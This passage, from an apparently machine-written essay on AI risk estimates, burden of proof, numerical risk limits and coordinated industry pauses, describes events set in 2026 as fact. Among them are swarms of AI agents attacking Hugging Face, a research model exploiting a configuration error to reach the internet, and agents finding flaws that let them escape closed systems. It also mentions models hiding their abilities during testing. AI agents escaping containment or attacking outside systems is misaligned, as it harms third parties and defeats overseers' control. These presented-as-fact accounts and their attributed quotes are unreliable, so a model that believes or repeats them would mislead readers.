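The head of an AI company gives an estimate near the top of this range, even though self-interest would seem to favor reporting a low risk. One possible reason is that people who expect AI to be extremely powerful are more likely both to fear it and to found companies that build it. Another is that a warning can advertise how powerful the product is. Self-interest may instead affect how much risk a developer thinks is worth taking, or how much safer he believes his own company is than its rivals.

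A person who finds 0.38% and 25% equally credible should treat the risk as about 13%, the average of the two. As with a safety argument that may be flawed, even moderate confidence in the higher figure raises the estimate far above the lower one. To decide on a particular launch, however, the developer needs to know how much it would add to the danger and how much safer it would be after a delay, and a general estimate of the chance of an AI disaster doesn't provide either.

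### Who should have to prove what

If nobody knows the risk, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Häggström puts it on developers, and he thinks their current tests can't show that the risk is small. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities or intentions during testing. The tests also take place after the company has given its own staff access to the system, and that access may itself be dangerous.

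These problems fit Ord and colleagues' formula. Suppose that a company's tests imply a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if they are reliable. If there is a 20% chance that they are unreliable, and a 5% risk in that case, the total is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%.

That is nearly eleven times what the tests imply. Repeating the tests will hardly lower the figure unless the company can also show that they are reliable.

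The main objection is that no new technology could meet such a standard, since nobody can prove that it will never cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The burden should therefore apply only if there is a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen, so most inventions would never face it.

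*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the worry that people could block almost anything by claiming that it has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster. It answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. It adds that uncertain and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that doing nothing is itself one of the options. So developers still have to justify the risk even if nobody has a precise estimate, but their critics also have to compare a launch with the dangers of waiting.

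How strict a risk limit should be is a separate question. British rules for nuclear waste called for efforts to reduce the risk of an accident that might kill about five people until it fell below one in a million per year. Kent scaled this up to the world's population and got a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He suggested 10⁻²² if future generations count as well. Critics called such limits utopian. Kent replied that physicists could almost certainly have reduced the uncertainty about RHIC by doing more theoretical work and starting with cautious experiments, and that society could revise a limit if it proved impossible to apply.

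Some physicists preferred to compare collider risks with the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe us out, about one in a billion a year. Kent objected that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes.

Kent's limits would rule out advanced AI for the foreseeable future, and they leave out the lives it might save. A less demanding rule could set the limit well below the break-even risk and require outside reviewers to include in their risk estimate the chance that the developer's argument is wrong. Even a limit of 1% would stop the company in the example above. Until testing improves, such a rule would in effect halt any system that nobody can test reliably.

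## Promises to stop, conditional restraint and agreements between rivals

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people should be willing to give up their freedom to attack one another if others give it up too, because someone who disarms alone only makes himself an easy victim. He thought we must always want peace but need not act on this until we have enough assurance that others will do the same.

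Many people who build AI take a similar view of their race. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, but said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

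Hobbes excused a man from disarming alone because he would be the victim of his own restraint. That excuse fits AI developers badly, because a developer that holds back mostly loses money and influence, while carrying on endangers billions of bystanders. The developer therefore has to show that stopping alone would leave those bystanders no safer. Even if it can, it still owes them a sincere willingness to stop when others do. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people have a duty to help create just institutions that don't yet exist, at least when this doesn't demand too much of them. For a developer that cites the lack of an agreement as its reason to continue, that means working for one.

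### Four policies for a developer who fears the race

The most demanding policy is to stop regardless of what rivals do. A developer that stops endangers nobody with its own systems and leaves its rivals with one less competitor to hurry them. Supporters of a ban want whole countries to act this way. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Such a law would bind American companies even if Chinese ones carried on.

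OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to stop in some circumstances. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

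Neither promise depends on rivals, but each company decides for itself when its promise applies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no reason to think he would notice if his belief were false. A company could answer this objection by publishing in advance the test results that would make it stop, and by letting outsiders run the tests.

Developers can also promise to stop if others do. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, dismisses this as a promise the company will never have to keep, arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

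OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides which rivals count as value-aligned.

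The value of a conditional promise depends on its condition. A developer that promises to stop only after every other developer in the world has stopped gives up nothing by promising. A sincere developer would name the few rivals whose restraint would be enough for it to stop, say what evidence of that restraint it would accept, and let inspectors into its own data centres before its rivals do the same.

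A less demanding policy is to slow down only as far as one's lead allows. Anthropic moved towards this in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it first released in September 2023. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

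Under this policy, the closer the race, the less time a developer can spend on precautions. A company three months ahead can spend up to three months on them, while a company level with its rivals can spend none, however dangerous its system is.

Companies can slow down for longer if they do it together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Their leads over one another are shorter, so a company acting alone might be able to delay by only three months before a domestic rival caught up. If they all slowed down together, they could delay for perhaps two to four times as long before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement among American companies would therefore be useful even if China never joined it.

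A developer can also keep working at full speed while seeking an agreement that would slow everyone down. It may have more influence over laws and industry standards if it stays near the front. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but replies that a leader that pulls its rivals towards better safety does the same with superintelligence.

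A developer following this policy could show that it is sincere only by supporting rules that reduce its own lead. Mowshowitz, borrowing a further test from the writer Scott Alexander, asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If rivals are the only obstacle to pausing, he could say that he would welcome a pause that bound them all. If he would oppose even that pause, rivals are not his main reason for continuing, and he has to justify the risk by the good he expects from AI.

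A developer can combine these policies, as Anthropic does. A developer's obligations depend on why stopping alone would not help. If its presence makes the race more dangerous, it must leave, even if it is working for a treaty. If its presence makes no difference or helps a little, it must still delay as far as that would reduce the danger, and make a conditional promise that rivals could realistically accept.

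### Why a conditional promise needs verification

Suppose two developers each promise to stop if the other stops. If both carry on, neither has broken its promise. Both could want to stop and still wait indefinitely for the other. They need to agree on a signal for both to stop at the same time, such as a date or a test result.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities, and it describes four versions of the scheme. In the simplest, pausing is voluntary and developers act under public pressure. In a stronger version, they agree beforehand on the conditions for a pause. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the last, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

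Once the pause begins, each developer needs to know whether the others are keeping to it. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 70% likely to stop as agreed. In an earlier example, a side that dreaded its rival's victory had to be 80% sure that the rival would hold back before it held back too, so 70% isn't enough. Now suppose that inspectors would catch a cheat half the time and would wrongly accuse an honest developer 5% of the time. If they report nothing wrong, the probability that the rival has stopped rises to

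(0.7 × 0.95)/(0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 82%.

Even fairly weak inspections can therefore make restraint reasonable. If they caught 90% of cheats, the figure would be 96%. But with one inspection a month, an honest developer has a 46% chance of being falsely accused at least once within a year, so an agreement that ended at the first accusation would probably not last long. The parties need a way to investigate an accusation before they start racing again.

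In his September essay, Amodei's main proposal for verification is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies and give them access similar to an employee's. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents and broken commitments. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

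Rival states have even more to hide, but they have sometimes accepted close inspection. Under a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends drawing on such experience to verify limits on AI between states that don't trust each other. AI is harder to inspect in one way, because a developer can copy a finished model over a network without moving anything through a gate that inspectors could watch.

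Competition law is another obstacle, because rival companies that agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel even if they mean to protect the public. Lawfare says that a coordinated pause raises this problem most acutely, and *Coordinated Pausing* also treats it as a major hurdle. A government could remove this obstacle by permitting safety agreements or by ordering the pause itself. A company that cites competition law as its reason for not agreeing to a pause should therefore ask for that permission.

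### Fixed limits on risk

Many hazardous industries have numerical limits that apply however hard their companies compete. The table gives some standard guidelines.

| Activity | Event | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an airliner | A technical failure that destroys the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Running an American nuclear reactor | Serious damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
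| Running a hazardous site in Britain | Death of any given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Running a chemical plant in the Netherlands | An accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 10 million a year |

The British figure is the most that regulators will normally tolerate. Below it, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, until it is about one in a million a year. Under the Dutch guideline, an accident that would kill ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely. If we extended that rule to 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 10⁻²³ a year, even lower than the strictest limit Kent suggested for particle colliders.

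Nobody could show that AI meets such a figure, because developers have no record of parts that fail independently at known rates. Aircraft engineers can show that a design meets their figure by testing its parts and combining the results. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former US official, who suggests judging AI companies as we judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. That works for accidents that happen often enough to count, but not for one that could kill everyone the first time.

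In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A risk threshold specifies how probable a given harm may become, while a capability threshold specifies what a model may be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. They want companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on capabilities, because risk estimates are unreliable. They also think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the acceptable level of risk.

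For example, suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a man-made pandemic. Analysts expect that ten people a year would try to start one if a model could guide them, and that each would have a 1% chance of success. The yearly risk would be about 10%, a thousand times the limit, so the model would need safeguards that stop about 99.9% of the attempts. A company can test for the ability and the safeguards more easily than it can estimate the chance of a pandemic directly. But the regulator still has to defend the guesses about how many people would try and how often they would succeed.

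Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without stating a probability behind them. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Its main measure of capability would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on such measures and on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold would require.

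Perplexity is easier to check than the probability of a disaster, because two companies can test their models on the same text. But it is an incomplete measure of danger, since two models may predict text equally well when only one has been trained to break into computer systems. OpenAI therefore wants other tests as well. It hasn't yet proposed a figure for any threshold.

A numerical limit also achieves little if the company that sets it can change it. Anthropic's policy once required a pause in certain conditions, but the company removed the requirement when it decided that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good. It may have sincerely changed its mind, but a limit meant to withstand competition has to hold even then. Amodei now wants a law that would let authorities block the training or release of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities.

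### What developers and governments did in 2026

In 2026, AI developers held back several times, usually without an agreement.

| Date | Event | Kind of restraint | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held back its model Mythos | Unilateral | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| July to September | OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training | Unilateral | From 11 days to several weeks |
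| September | Anthropic and then OpenAI promised access for evaluators | Unilateral, then matched | Staff time and some secrecy |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unilateral | Sales of a new model |
| September | Six companies signed a White House accord | Agreed but voluntary | Audits, but no delay |
| September | The US and China set up an AI incident hotline | Agreed | Almost nothing |
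| November | Anthropic postponed training its next model | Unilateral | At least six weeks |

The summer pauses followed incidents in which AI agents attacked computer systems outside their tests. In the most serious incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

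OpenAI stopped training again in September, and even an 11-day pause gave it time to find and fix real security problems. It stopped after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses.

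In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less convinced and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

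These endorsements require no sacrifice by themselves, and a company can slow one training run while raising the money for many larger ones. OpenAI did put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

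The White House accord of 29 September is closer to a common agreement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by that date. None of these steps limits how fast anyone develops AI, but auditors who learn how each company works could later help verify a limit. The hotline with China is a smaller step. It could help the two governments respond to an accident, but neither can use it to check what the other is training.

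#### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed its next training run from November to January, which is the clearest case of restraint that no incident prompted. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

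Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. It also points out that the company kept releasing products and that its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though a change in stock indexes may explain part of the rise. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement to investors could have had legal consequences, so the delay was probably real, though how much it cost the company is much less clear.

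Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei says this gives researchers time to study the model and prevents the tightest loop, in which each new model immediately starts improving the next (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The company may still use the model for safety research during those 14 days, and it decides for itself which projects qualify.

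Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic waits alone. The gap roughly indicates how much more restraint he thinks a company can accept when its rivals are under the same rule. A sceptic could also read it as a sign that it is easier to ask for rules than to follow them.

### Whether restraint is possible in a race

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down more than once while their main rivals kept working, which disproves the claim that no company in a race will ever slow down alone. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, during OpenAI's September pause, but OpenAI still waited until October to resume training.

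But these delays were short. In the earlier example, the risk at launch started at 30% and halved every five years. Six weeks of safety research would lower it only to about 29.5%. If the risk halved every year instead, six weeks would lower it to 27.7% and a full year to 15%. Work aimed at a known weakness may lower risk faster than these average rates, as OpenAI's repairs probably did. Even so, six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, the shorter delay that Amodei says could greatly reduce the danger.

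Most of the pauses also served the companies' own interests. A developer whose agents have attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop until it fixes the problem. These cases show that companies will interrupt their work to repair their own systems, but they are weaker evidence that a company would give up its place in the race to protect the public from a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

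Nobody has yet had to honour a promise to stop if others stop, because the condition has never been met. Nor has anyone tested whether American and Chinese developers would allow the inspections that a joint pause would need. It is therefore hard to be confident that China would never agree to slow down, since that depends on how its government would answer an offer with real inspections, and a hotline is little evidence of that. There is also no example to support the claim that a pause would hold if companies tried it.

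Anthropic will soon face a harder choice about whether to postpone training again, which it has said it will do if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by January 2027. If it postponed while OpenAI and Google were training more capable models, it would lose more ground every week. Outside evaluators could make its decision much more informative by publishing, before January, what they would count as good enough.
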